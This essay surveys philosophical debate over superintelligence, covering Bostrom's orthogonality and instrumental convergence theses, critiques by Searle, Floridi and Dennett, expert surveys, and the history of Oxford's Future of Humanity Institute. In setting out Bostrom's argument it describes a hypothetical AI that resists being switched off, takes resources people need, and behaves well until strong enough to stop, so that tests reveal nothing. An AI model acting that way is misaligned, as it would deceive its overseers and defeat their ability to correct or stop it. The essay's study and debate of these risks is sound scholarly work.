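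Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anybody to act, because action also requires a desire. If he was right, a machine could learn every moral truth without being moved to act on any of them. Bostrom argued that his thesis might survive even if Hume was wrong. The machine might have another desire strong enough to outweigh any that its moral beliefs produced. It might be extremely intelligent and never acquire those beliefs. Or its workings might be so alien that nothing in it corresponded to a belief or a desire.

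These replies make the thesis hard to refute, partly because it is only about which agents are possible. Bostrom noted that it does not imply that giving a machine a chosen goal would be easy in practice. A critic can accept the thesis and still expect the machines people actually build to have decent goals. Bostrom doubted this because he thought a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would probably be easier to build into a machine than human values. That is a claim about engineering, and he hardly argues for it in the paper. It seems plausible if programmers write the goal down explicitly, but it is less clear for systems that learn from huge amounts of human writing, as most leading ones now do.

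### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom's second thesis was that some things are useful for almost any purpose, so agents with very different final goals would have reason to seek them. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had already called tendencies to seek such things "basic drives". Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Nobody has a drive to file a tax return, for example, even though doing so helps most people achieve their goals.

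Bostrom discussed five of these means: survival, keeping one's present final goals, greater intelligence, better technology, and resources. A machine that calculates digits of pi need not care about its own survival, but it will calculate fewer digits if somebody switches it off. More computers or a better program would let it calculate more.

Bostrom allowed that each of the five instrumental goals has exceptions. An agent might change its goals to win other agents' trust, for example by coming to value keeping promises for its own sake and letting the others check that it does. An agent may also have better uses for its resources than greater intelligence. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

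Bostrom argued that even a machine with a modest goal might seek unlimited resources. His example was a machine whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Suppose that it has made them and is 99.9 per cent sure that it counted correctly. One more inspection would raise this to 99.99 per cent, and a second to 99.999 per cent. If success is worth 1 to the machine and failure 0, the first inspection is worth 0.0009 and the second 0.00009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so a machine with no better use for its resources will keep inspecting, and may seek more equipment for the task.

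This depends on the inspections carrying no penalty. If each one subtracts 0.0001 from the machine's utility, a second is not worthwhile and the machine stops after the first. Bostrom acknowledged this condition. Designers could therefore in principle build a machine that stops when it should, but they would have to set the right penalty for everything it might do.

The argument applies best to a superintelligence with no serious rivals. If other powerful agents already hold the available resources, a latecomer may gain nothing by trying to expand. Bostrom admitted that competition between superintelligences complicated the argument in ways nobody yet fully understood.

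He concluded that people could not infer from a machine's good conduct that it had good goals, and this conclusion does not depend on such details. A machine might help people because helping them is currently the best way to calculate more digits of pi. If it ever came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, its behaviour would change at once.

### *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (Oxford University Press, 2014) made the two theses part of a longer argument. He still expected superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI, and thought it might be too powerful for anyone to stop. The orthogonality thesis implied that people could not rely on it to have good goals. Instrumental convergence implied that even a harmless-sounding goal could give it reason to take resources that people need and to remove anyone who might interfere.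 A weak machine with such a goal would also have reason to behave well until it was strong enough not to need to, so tests of its behaviour might reveal nothing. Bostrom concluded that people should learn how to control a superintelligence before anybody builds one, because they might not get a second chance.

Bostrom was less certain about dates than many readers assumed. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, a 2015 article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes his view that experts gave too little probability to human-level AI arriving late in the century or after it. He joked that the expected date had receded by one year every year since the 1940s. He suggested that twenty years appealed to forecasters because it was soon enough to get attention and about as long as the rest of their careers.

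In the last chapter, Bostrom proposed what he called philosophy with a deadline. Philosophers would postpone some of the eternal questions and leave them to more competent successors, such as a well-designed superintelligence or enhanced human beings. In the meantime, they could help make sure that there would be such successors.

The book reached far more people than the papers had. In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Brundage called it a seminal contribution and mentioned that Bill Gates and Elon Musk had recommended it, but he complained that people often misrepresented Bostrom's ideas. Machine-learning researchers were also divided over the book.

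### Searle's review

Searle reviewed *Superintelligence* in The New York Review of Books of 9 October 2014, together with *The Fourth Revolution* by the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi. The review, "What Your Computer Can't Know", extended his Chinese room argument from what computers understand to what they might do.

Searle distinguished features of the world that exist whatever anybody thinks, such as mountains and molecules, from features that depend on people's attitudes, such as money and marriage. He put machine computation in the second group. The circuits switch on and off by themselves, but the switching counts as addition or chess only because people interpret it that way. Searle inferred that machines have no intelligence of their own and need conscious beings to make sense of what they do, according to a summary of the argument in The Hedgehog Review (2014).

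He concluded from this that superintelligent computers could not set out to destroy humanity, because they would have no beliefs, desires or motivations to act on. He agreed that a person could program robots to kill everyone they recognised as human, but the motive would then belong to the programmer. He also agreed that a computer's behaviour is enough for many purposes, such as flying aeroplanes. But if people are afraid of a malicious superintelligence, he wrote, "it is important that the malicious motivation should be real", and he held that it could be real only if the machine was conscious.

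In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Colin McGinn, another well-known philosopher of mind, recommended the review to younger philosophers as a model of how to write for the public.

A serious weakness of Searle's review is that it treats Bostrom as predicting malice, which he did not. Bostrom's example of a machine that makes paperclips involves no hostility to people. According to MIRI, the book says that its definition of superintelligence leaves consciousness open, and a footnote adds that a machine could have true intentionality, contrary to Searle's view, but that this seems irrelevant to the book's concerns. Searle mentioned neither passage. He also wrote that Bostrom was warning of an "impending apocalypse", which does not fit Bostrom's caution about dates.

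### Whether a machine needs real desires

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied before the magazine's cover date. His *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014) argued that Searle had things backwards, because the danger lies in what a machine does and its inner life is irrelevant. Self-driving cars can kill people, which is why Google worked hard to make its own safe. Hibbard expected much greater danger from computers that ran the world economy and kept everybody company. He also criticised Searle's remark that behaviour is irrelevant if the inner processes are wrong. That remark is reasonable in context, since Searle was discussing how to build an artificial brain, but it would be a bad guide to which machines are dangerous.

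In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argued that Searle's conclusion does not follow even if the Chinese room argument is sound. Searle had admitted that a computer might duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Such a computer would need something inside it that functions as a desire, which Häggström called a "z-desire", with the z standing for "zombie". Since a person can come to want Manchester United to win the league, the duplicate can form the corresponding z-desire. A person can also come to want to wipe out humanity, and Searle has given no reason why the duplicate could not form that z-desire too.

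Häggström's other example was a chess program that improves by playing against itself. Its programmers want it to win but do not tell it how. After many games it may come to favour putting both rooks on the same file whenever the pawns are arranged in a certain way. Even if Searle is right that the program does not really want its rooks there, it will play just as well.

A machine can also cause harm without planning to hurt anybody. MIRI's article quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who pointed out that a machine will often push anything its goal leaves out to an extreme. Suppose a program runs a factory beside a river and its goal mentions only the factory's output. Each unit of river water used for cooling adds a little output, up to a hundred units, so the program will use all hundred and the fish will die. MIRI gives a real case from 2012, when faulty trading software at Knight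 Capital lost $440 million in forty-five minutes. Searle could say that these are accidents and that people are responsible for them, which may settle who is to blame but doesn't make the accidents less likely.

These replies show that a machine without real desires could do great harm, but not that it would do what Bostrom describes. A chess program will give up its queen to avoid checkmate, but it will do nothing to stop its opponent from pulling out the plug, because its calculations cover only the board. Bostrom's scenario requires a machine whose calculations cover the world, including itself and the people who might switch it off, and which keeps pursuing the same goal in many different situations. MIRI accepted that such a machine would have to work very differently from Deep Blue.

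So Searle would have had a better argument if he had claimed that only a conscious being could plan on that scale, which MIRI conceded nobody could rule out. But he could hardly claim this after admitting that a program might match everything a human brain does outwardly. Dreyfus was better placed to make such an argument because he had always disputed claims about what computers could do.

Selmer Bringsjord also published a refutation of Searle's review, although he too rejected the prospect of superintelligence. He had argued in 2012 that AI would never reach even the human level, and in a 2022 interview with Mind Matters he called Good's intelligence explosion a "mathematical impossibility".

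The philosopher Ahti-Veikko Pietarinen answered Bringsjord's article at a 2016 conference on robots in Aarhus. The full title of his paper, *What your computer still can't know*, describes it as a refutation of Bringsjord's refutation of Searle's refutation of Bostrom and Floridi. Pietarinen argued that an ordinary computer cannot compute "consequential information" unless somebody's observations of its output are part of the process. This supports Searle on what a machine's output means, but it would protect people from the machine only if it also limited what the machine could do, and a trading program can bankrupt a firm before anybody looks at its output.

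### Floridi's two churches

Like Searle, Floridi thought that computers understand nothing. In *The Fourth Revolution* he argued that Copernicus, Darwin and Freud had in turn removed people from the centre of the universe, the animal kingdom and the realm of reason, and that Turing had then removed them from the centre of the world of information. Searle's review nevertheless criticised Floridi for believing in real artificial intelligence and for holding that reality consists of information. Floridi replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that he believed neither.

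One point in the letter bears on Searle's case against Bostrom. Floridi thought Searle was wrong to sort everything into what depends on observers and what does not. Whether something is food, for example, depends on both the substance and the animal that eats it, but sand is never food, whatever anybody thinks. Floridi said the information in a train timetable similarly depends on both the message and its recipient. Searle answered mainly by quoting a sentence from Floridi's book, that what is real is informational, and asking whether Floridi now denied it.

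The following spring, Floridi attacked both sides in a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association. *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.* (Floridi 2015) describes them as two rival churches. Singularitarians believe that superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that it may well dominate humanity, and that the present generation must prevent this or ensure that it turns out well. AItheists, with Searle as his main example, believe that computers cannot think because they only manipulate symbols, and that there is nothing to worry about. "H.A.L." stands for "Humanity At Large", which Floridi considered the real problem.

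Floridi granted that true AI is logically possible but called it "utterly implausible". He also granted that people would be in deep trouble if a superintelligence appeared, but said they would be in even deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared. He was right that "if A, then disaster" is no reason to worry unless A has some real chance of happening. But the joke works against Bostrom only if superintelligence is about as unlikely as the Horsemen.

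One of Floridi's reasons was that exponential growth does not last. He borrowed an example from *The Economist*, which had observed that the average American turkey grew from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to more than 30. At that rate, turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years and bigger than the planet within 6,000. Real growth usually follows an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. This is a good answer to anyone who relies on the growth of computing power, as Kurzweil often did, but Chalmers had explicitly declined to rely on it. Growth could also level off well above the human level.

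Floridi's better reason was that nobody had any idea how to begin building true AI, partly because people understand so little about their own brains. In 2015 many AI researchers would have agreed. But it is hard to infer from this that nobody will build it for a very long time. MIRI made this point against the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought that human-level AI was probably centuries away. In 1850 nobody knew how to build an aeroplane, and a sensible person could have doubted that anyone would soon, but that ignorance was no evidence that it would take centuries. Engineers also don't always need to understand a natural ability before building something that does the same job. Floridi's own example was the dishwasher, which doesn't wash dishes the way a person does.

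He used the dishwasher to explain how machines could surpass people at more and more tasks while remaining "no cleverer than a toaster". This view weakens his mockery of Bostrom. If those tasks came to include scientific research, military strategy and computer design, calling the machines unintelligent would not make them safer, and they would be superintelligent in every way that matters to Bostrom's argument.

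Floridi expected the list to stop growing because he thought that machines succeed where people have "enveloped" the world, or rearranged it to suit the machines. A dishwasher works inside a box built for it, and a navigation program needs digital maps and satellite signals. On this view, machines have no general ability that would let them work outside the places people have prepared. This is a substantive disagreement with Bostrom about how far such methods can go, but Floridi gives it only about a paragraph in the newsletter article, much less space than he gives to jokes about churches.

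Floridi also offered to bet that no program would win the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest based on Turing's test, before 16 July 2018. If one did, he would eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates. No program won the medal. Language models improved rapidly soon afterwards, which would have made the same bet much riskier.

### Dennett and the charge of distraction

Floridi's moral complaint was that worrying about superintelligence is "irresponsibly distracting". He called it a rich-world preoccupation that made people forget famine, poverty, terrorism and environmental disaster. Dennett made a similar complaint the same year in an essay for the website Edge, *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, but he was worried about a more specific danger.

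Dennett thought that the singularity had the marks of an urban legend, since it had some scientific plausibility and was enjoyably frightening. In his view the real danger was that people would hand control to machines that cannot think. Each step towards this makes sense on its own. A calculator is quicker than pencil and paper, and satellite navigation is better than most people at finding the way. If a diagnostic program makes fewer mistakes than any doctor, it would be wrong not to use it, and a doctor who overruled it would risk a malpractice suit. People may eventually forget how to manage without machines, and civilisation may be run by machines that are "basically clueless in almost all regards".

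On this point Dennett sounded much like Searle. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, summarised Searle as saying that computers, like fire and nuclear reactions, are dangerous only when people misuse them. Dennett and Searle still disagreed about whether a computer could ever have a mind, but they agreed that existing computers did not have one and that the concern was how people used them.

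The danger Dennett presented as an alternative to Bostrom's may be closer to it than he allowed. Bostrom worried about a machine that takes control, while Dennett described people handing control to machines because they are useful. That temptation will grow as the machines become more capable, and a superintelligence already put in charge of a power station would have little need to seize it. Some of Dennett's remedies, such as not trusting a machine beyond its competence and keeping human skills in practice, would make sense against either danger.

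Floridi's charge of distraction cannot show that Bostrom was wrong about superintelligence, because people can be distracted by something true. His complaint about priorities depends on his separate argument that superintelligence was implausible. If the chance of catastrophe were negligible, any time spent on it would be wasted, but if it were 1 per cent, the comparison with famine would be much harder to make, and Floridi did not attempt the comparison at those odds.

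Dennett addressed priorities more directly. He imagined someone asking whether it would be prudent to start planning now, even if the singularity was a thousand years away, and answered that such alarms drew attention from a much closer danger. This is a good reason only if worrying about superintelligence reduces the effort people put into the closer danger. Sometimes it may, since newspapers have limited space and foundations have limited money. But it could also increase that effort, if reading about superintelligence leads someone to take an interest in how much authority hospitals give to software. Neither Dennett nor Floridi offered evidence about which happens more often.

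Bostrom's advice to postpone the eternal questions was also a claim about priorities, and implied that most philosophers were the ones who were distracted. It has the same kind of weakness, because a specialist in ancient metaphysics who drops the subject will not necessarily be any use on the control of machines, and Bostrom could not say how much philosophers would contribute. In his favour, little would be lost by the postponement if he turned out to be wrong, because questions that have lasted since Plato can probably wait another few decades. Famine is more urgent, so his argument works better against metaphysics than against the problems on Floridi's list.

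## 2012 to 2020: what surveys found

Searle, Dreyfus, Bostrom and Chalmers had unusually strong views on machine minds, so their disagreements are a poor guide to what other philosophers thought. Müller and Bostrom tried to measure opinion more widely by sending a questionnaire to about 550 people between November 2012 and May 2013. They received 170 replies.

They chose four groups. The first was the 88 participants in Müller's 2011 Thessaloniki conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. The second was the 111 people at two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, most of whom wanted the field to return to its original aim of building a general thinking machine. The other two were the roughly 250 members of the Greek association for AI and the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

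For the main question, respondents gave the years by which they expected a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do most human jobs no worse than an ordinary person does them. They could also tick "never". For the next two questions, they had to assume that such a machine would eventually exist. They estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within thirty years of its arrival, then divided 100 per cent among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "existential catastrophe".

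| Group | Replies | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (median year) | Far beyond humans within 30 years after that (median) | Existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Artificial general intelligence conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
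| Most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |

### Theorists and engineers

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the Thessaloniki group was more worried about AI than the most cited authors were. Someone who had read only the sceptical philosophers Searle and Floridi and the worried technical writers Good and Yudkowsky might expect the opposite, since Müller and Bostrom report that the Thessaloniki group mostly did no technical work and was often critical of claims that progress in AI would be easy. Yet the group's median date was two years earlier than that of the most cited authors, and it gave more than twice their probability of existential catastrophe. On average, it gave a 41 per cent chance to the two good outcomes, compared with 60 per cent among the most cited authors.

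The Thessaloniki theorists included more people who gave very distant dates. Their mean year for a 50 per cent chance was 2092, against 2072 for the cited authors, and their median year for a 90 per cent chance was ten years later. Some of the theorists were therefore more sceptical about timing, but the typical member of the group was not.

The gap between the two groups' estimates of catastrophe depends on very few people. If three of the 29 cited authors had answered 100 per cent instead of zero, the group's average would have matched the theorists'. The estimates also assume that the machine exists. Suppose a theorist sees a 10 per cent chance that anyone will build it and an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe if someone does, which is an overall risk of 1.8 per cent. An engineer who is certain that it will exist and puts the chance of catastrophe at 8 per cent is much more worried, but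 the survey would make the theorist look more worried.

Müller and Bostrom suggest that the division is between "theoretical" groups, including the Oxford conference participants, and "technical" ones. But they also say that the vast majority of the Oxford participants did technical work. Both of the more worried groups had attended events that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and knew who was asking. Bostrom had spoken at Thessaloniki, and one of the Oxford conferences was about the risks of general AI. People who already worried about these risks may have been more likely to attend, and those who attended had heard the case for worrying. The survey cannot separate these effects from the effect of being a philosopher.

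The sample also contains few philosophers. Only 20 respondents gave philosophy as their main discipline, while 107 gave computer science. Even if all 20 came from the Thessaloniki group, they would make up less than half of its 43 respondents. The authors put the anonymous raw data online, but the paper gives no results by discipline. Its figures therefore reflect the views of people interested enough in the theory of AI to attend a conference on it, which a specialist in Aristotle or medical ethics probably would not have done.

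The wording of a survey question may affect the results as much as the choice of respondents. Müller and Bostrom also published previously unreported votes from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College that many prominent AI researchers attended. There, 41 per cent of 123 voters said that machines would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In Müller and Bostrom's own survey, in 2012 and 2013, only 4 per cent said there would never be a 50 per cent chance of a machine that could do most jobs. The respondents differed, but the second question also set a lower standard, because a machine might do most jobs without simulating every aspect of human intelligence.

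### Dreyfus's refusal

Dreyfus, who had been a keynote speaker at Thessaloniki, declined to take part. He told the organisers that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". He thought that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided and ignored the failure of all work in AI, and that even writing the questions was a waste of time.

Dreyfus could have expressed his opinion in the questionnaire. Respondents could tick "never", and they could also say that no research method would ever contribute to high-level machine intelligence, as nearly 18 per cent did. But Dreyfus had a point about the framing, since respondents had to assume in two of the four main questions that such intelligence would eventually exist, which he disputed.

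His answer would also not have affected the published dates, because Müller and Bostrom left everyone who ticked "never" out of the averages. This hardly matters for the 50 per cent question, where only seven people ticked "never", but 28 ticked it for the 90 per cent question. The paper's abstract gives 2075 as the median year for a 90 per cent chance. If half of the other 142 respondents chose 2075 or earlier, they make up only about 42 per cent of everyone who replied.

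The researchers knew that people who thought the idea was confused might be less likely to respond. Their letter to the most cited authors had asked for a reply "even (or especially)" from anyone who considered the exercise futile. They later chose 11 of the Thessaloniki non-respondents and 17 of the cited authors at random and pressed them by personal email. One of the 11 and two of the 17 answered. The two cited authors expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their group's median. The Thessaloniki respondent expected it decades later than that group's median but earlier than its mean.

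Müller and Bostrom said that the sample was too small for a confident judgement, but that they had found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates. This is a generous reading of three replies, one of which gave a date decades later than their headline figure. The other 25 people did not reply even after a personal appeal, and they are the ones most likely to have felt as Dreyfus did. If all 45 of the Thessaloniki non-respondents would have ticked "never", more than half of the people invited to take part there rejected the whole prospect. That is surely too many, because a number of the 45 had come for a workshop about philosophy and the web and may have had no opinion, but the check cannot show how many were sceptics.

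Other experts have turned down surveys for similar reasons. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part in a later poll of AI researchers because he thought many of its questions assumed a doomer's perspective. A commenter on Daily Nous' *Input Sought on New Questions for Upcoming PhilPapers Survey of Philosophers*, which listed draft questions, said they would refuse to answer the survey, though they might be more open to it if every question allowed the answer "it's complicated".

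### The PhilPapers Survey

That survey went ahead in October and November 2020. Chalmers ran it with the philosopher David Bourget for PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing. They invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed it. It reached far more philosophers than the earlier questionnaire, but asked about machine minds, not superintelligence.

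About a thousand people answered each of the relevant questions. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* count those who accepted a view together with those who leaned towards it:

| Question | Results |
|---|---|
| Does the Chinese room understand? | No 67%, yes 18% |
| Are some future AI systems conscious? | Yes 39%, no 27% |
| Are some current AI systems conscious? | Yes 3%, no 82% |
| What is the best theory of consciousness? | Functionalism 33%, dualism 22%, identity theory 13%, panpsychism 8%, eliminativism 5% |
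| Does a person survive if a digital emulation replaces the brain? | No 54%, yes 27% |

Forty years after Searle published the Chinese room argument, most philosophers agreed with his verdict on the room. They could do so without accepting his general conclusion about programs. The Churchlands, for example, thought the room might be a misleading guide to what symbols could do on a much larger scale. Even someone who agrees with Searle completely can expect conscious machines, since he allowed that an artificial device might have the brain's causal powers. So the first two rows of the table are compatible.

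Functionalism was the most popular theory of consciousness, but two thirds of respondents did not choose it. Chalmers's decision to define intelligence by behaviour therefore looks sensible, because an argument for superintelligence that relied on functionalism would have started with a premise that most of the profession did not hold.

The survey result shows that Corabi and Schneider's pessimism about uploading was the more common view. Respondents were less pessimistic about a similar puzzle, in which a teletransporter destroys a person's body and builds a copy from new matter. In that case, 40 per cent said the person dies and 35 per cent said the person survives. The difference suggests that some philosophers thought a digital copy would lose something that a biological one would keep.

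Some specialists differed from the rest of the profession. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a forum post that selects figures mainly from leading departments, reports that 43 per cent of 92 philosophers of mind believed in future conscious AI, the same share as among all philosophers in those departments. Among 44 philosophers of cognitive science, 50 per cent believed in it, and 34 per cent thought that the Chinese room understands, compared with 15 per cent of the philosophers of mind. These gaps call for some caution because each person in a group of 44 accounts for more than two percentage points.

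*Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023) describes the same survey differently, reporting that a slight majority of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards the idea of conscious future AI and that fewer than 10 per cent rejected it. The majority figure may cover a different set of departments from the forum post's. The 10 per cent figure leaves out people who only leaned against the idea, so opposition looks smaller than in the table above.

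In *PhilPapers survey mini-series*, Pablo (2019) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict what percentage of philosophers would accept consciousness in future AI systems. The 59 forecasters who responded collectively guessed about 53 per cent, higher than the actual result of 39 per cent.

One question bears more directly on Bostrom's case, though it never mentions machines. The question was whether a person who sincerely makes a moral judgement must be motivated, at least to some degree, to act on it. Of the 1,429 who answered, 41 per cent said yes and 39 per cent said no. Those who said no should have little trouble with the orthogonality thesis, and those who said yes could still accept it, since Bostrom had argued that it might hold even if moral beliefs do motivate. The answers therefore suggest that the thesis was not wildly at odds with what philosophers already believed,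 though an even split on moral motivation does not imply an even split on the thesis.

### What the survey left out

None of the hundred questions in PhilPapers' *Survey questions* is about superintelligence, the intelligence explosion or the risks of AI. Chalmers's planning document, *PhilPapers Survey 2020* (2020), has a longer list of questions that the organisers considered, including "Human-level artificial intelligence: possible or impossible", which they dropped. No question on the longer list is about whether advanced AI would be dangerous.

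Hostility is unlikely to explain why the 2020 survey left out superintelligence, given that one organiser had written the best-known philosophical paper on the singularity. The organisers were not avoiding new technology either, since they asked whether human genetic engineering is permissible. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers admit that the questions leaned towards traditional topics, partly because more people were familiar with them. Superintelligence may still have seemed too unfamiliar. But familiarity cannot have been a strict requirement, because the organisers kept a probability puzzle called Sleeping Beauty, which only 429 philosophers answered, while 702 skipped it or said they did not know it well enough. The omission is at most weak evidence that superintelligence was not yet a standard subject.

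The survey's answers about machine minds cannot replace answers to the question it left out. Joan, one of the five invented philosophers from the beginning, would say that the Chinese room does not understand, yet she accepts every claim about superintelligence, including that it would be dangerous. Ruth might say that some future AI systems will be conscious, because the question set no date and she is thinking of a thousand years from now. Tom and Paul could give identical answers to all hundred questions and still disagree about whether a university should pay anyone to work on the subject. We therefore cannot count the 67 per cent who sided with Searle about the room as opponents of Bostrom, or the 39 per cent who expected conscious machines as his supporters.

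### Later surveys

Nobody seems to have put the missing question to a representative sample of philosophers since. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed AI researchers and the public. *AI consciousness & moral status* (Luong 2024) came closer by inviting experts to take a ten-minute survey on conscious AI, modelled on PhilPapers. Its topics included existential risk, such as competition for resources between people and conscious machines. That topic would not cover a paperclip maker that feels nothing, the kind of machine Bostrom's critics and defenders had argued about most.

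The sample was also a problem. On the project's page, *AI Consciousness & Moral Status Survey (AI CoMS)*, the organisers asked readers to share an open link as widely as possible, and they wanted replies from industry as well as universities. Without a list of people invited, nobody can calculate a response rate or tell which philosophers did not respond. The organisers do not appear to have published any results.

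Another survey, which did include some philosophers of mind, asked 67 experts about digital minds, meaning computer systems with subjective experience. They typically put the chance that such minds are possible in principle at 90 per cent and the chance that somebody will create them at 73 per cent. They were much more confident than the PhilPapers respondents, but people who research digital minds are more likely than other philosophers to think them possible. In an interview, PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, the researcher Lucius Caviola explained that the sample was mixed because few such specialists exist. Caviola also pointed out that a system might have a strong capacity for experience without especially sophisticated thinking, so even these experts were not necessarily forecasting a superintelligence.

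## 2005 to 2025: research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge

Chalmers wanted a hundred people to think hard about a singularity, but philosophy departments were not advertising jobs for specialists in superintelligence. At Oxford and Cambridge, donors funded separate institutes where philosophers could work on the subject with computer scientists, economists and others. The institutes gave their researchers a respected affiliation, but few researchers got the permanent posts and regular teaching that tie most philosophers to a department.

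### A three-year project at Oxford

In 2005 James Martin, an information-technology entrepreneur who also wrote about the future, gave Oxford more than £70 million, the largest gift it had ever received. A small part of it paid for a few people to work at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute for three years. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, repeats a story that Oxford seated Bostrom next to Martin at a dinner for donors, though the details are hazy.

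The institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy and began with three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. One was Anders Sandberg, whom Bostrom knew from the Extropians' mailing list. Both lodged in the house of Derek Parfit, one of the most influential moral philosophers of the time, and Bostrom collected the other lodgers' rent.

The Future of Humanity Institute's early work had to satisfy people with more conventional interests. In the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls that members felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as research, and that faculty from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels. From 2006 to 2008, the European Union funded the institute's first major project, on the ethics of human enhancement. The researchers produced what the grant required and tried to protect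 some time for the questions they cared about more. By July 2007 they had published 40 journal papers and 5 books, though Sandberg admits that a fair amount of this may have been done to fulfil grants.

AI became a main subject only after 2009, when Bostrom started a book about existential risk. Its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*. The institute hired two technical researchers on AI safety, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. It also hosted several conferences on AI, including one in 2013 that Dennett attended.

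The institute's researchers did not have to teach, and over the years they felt less pressure to publish in the usual journals. But their contracts lasted two or three years, and only about 30 per cent of the people hired were offered an extension. Sandberg defends this policy by arguing that Oxford makes it almost impossible to fire anyone, so short contracts were the only way to take a chance on unusual candidates.

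The policy was riskier for a young philosopher who hoped for a permanent job elsewhere. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". A hiring committee in another philosophy department would probably have shared the faculty's preference. The institute started a scholarship scheme for doctoral students in 2018, but it took them from almost every part of the university, including law, engineering and zoology. This breadth suited the study of humanity's future, but it made the scheme an inefficient way to train philosophy lecturers.

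### Where Oxford's money came from

The institute was short of money for its first decade. Its position improved after *Superintelligence* became a bestseller. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, gave its researchers grants in 2015 from a fund that came mostly from Elon Musk. Later the largest donor was Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation had close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and time. Sandberg gives these figures for the main grants and donations:

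| Donor | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Martin's school at Oxford | £1.3 million | 2006–2012 | Founding the institute and keeping it going |
| The same school | £1.2 million | 2012–2014 | Long-range technological change |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million | 2013–2016 | Risks from insurers' shared use of the same models |
| Private individuals | £0.76 million | Before 2016 | Donations |
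| Future of Life Institute | $1.8 million | 2015 | Grants to the institute's researchers |
| European Research Council | €2 million | Mid-2010s | Decisions under radical uncertainty |
| Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million | 2017 | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million | 2018 | Largely unrestricted support |

The 2018 grant was about three times as large as the amounts in the first four rows combined, and was the largest donation the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received. Just before the pandemic, the institute had around 40 staff, plus interns and visitors. According to Ough, it had become larger than the faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

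Much of the £13.3 million remained unspent. Sandberg says the faculty had too little administrative capacity to make the appointments, and that it later stopped the institute from hiring. The institute's largest team, which worked on how governments and companies should manage AI, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. It became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

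### The freeze and the closure

According to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, the faculty imposed a freeze on hiring and fundraising in 2020. Ough attributes the hiring freeze to the university rather than the faculty, and says the institute sometimes negotiated exceptions. Staff left as their contracts ran out, and by June 2022 the headcount had fallen to its 2017 level. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

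Oxford has said little about why it closed the Future of Humanity Institute. It told Ough that it regularly considers the best structures for academic research and had decided to close the institute after doing so. In another statement, which *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* quotes from Daily Nous, the university called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers for an important contribution.

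Bostrom told Ough that the university had given a more specific reason, that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. He also thought that the faculty had a different culture from the institute's. When somebody who taught ancient philosophy retired after forty years, he said, the faculty would hire another person to teach it, whereas he wanted to hire quickly and change topics as the world changed. He wished he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020, when new rules and procedures were making its work much harder.

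Sandberg's report describes a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Getting one small grant into the institute's account took 308 emails, even after the funder and the university had both approved it. Sandberg also blames the institute, which he says put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages.

Other former members were more critical of the management. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the institute's former administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". For example, staff used Gmail when they were supposed to use Outlook, and travelled without risk assessments. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the institute's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated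 badly and had put his own research ahead of the institute's relations with the university. The letter eventually reached the faculty, and Bostrom told Ough that this set the institute back by about a year.

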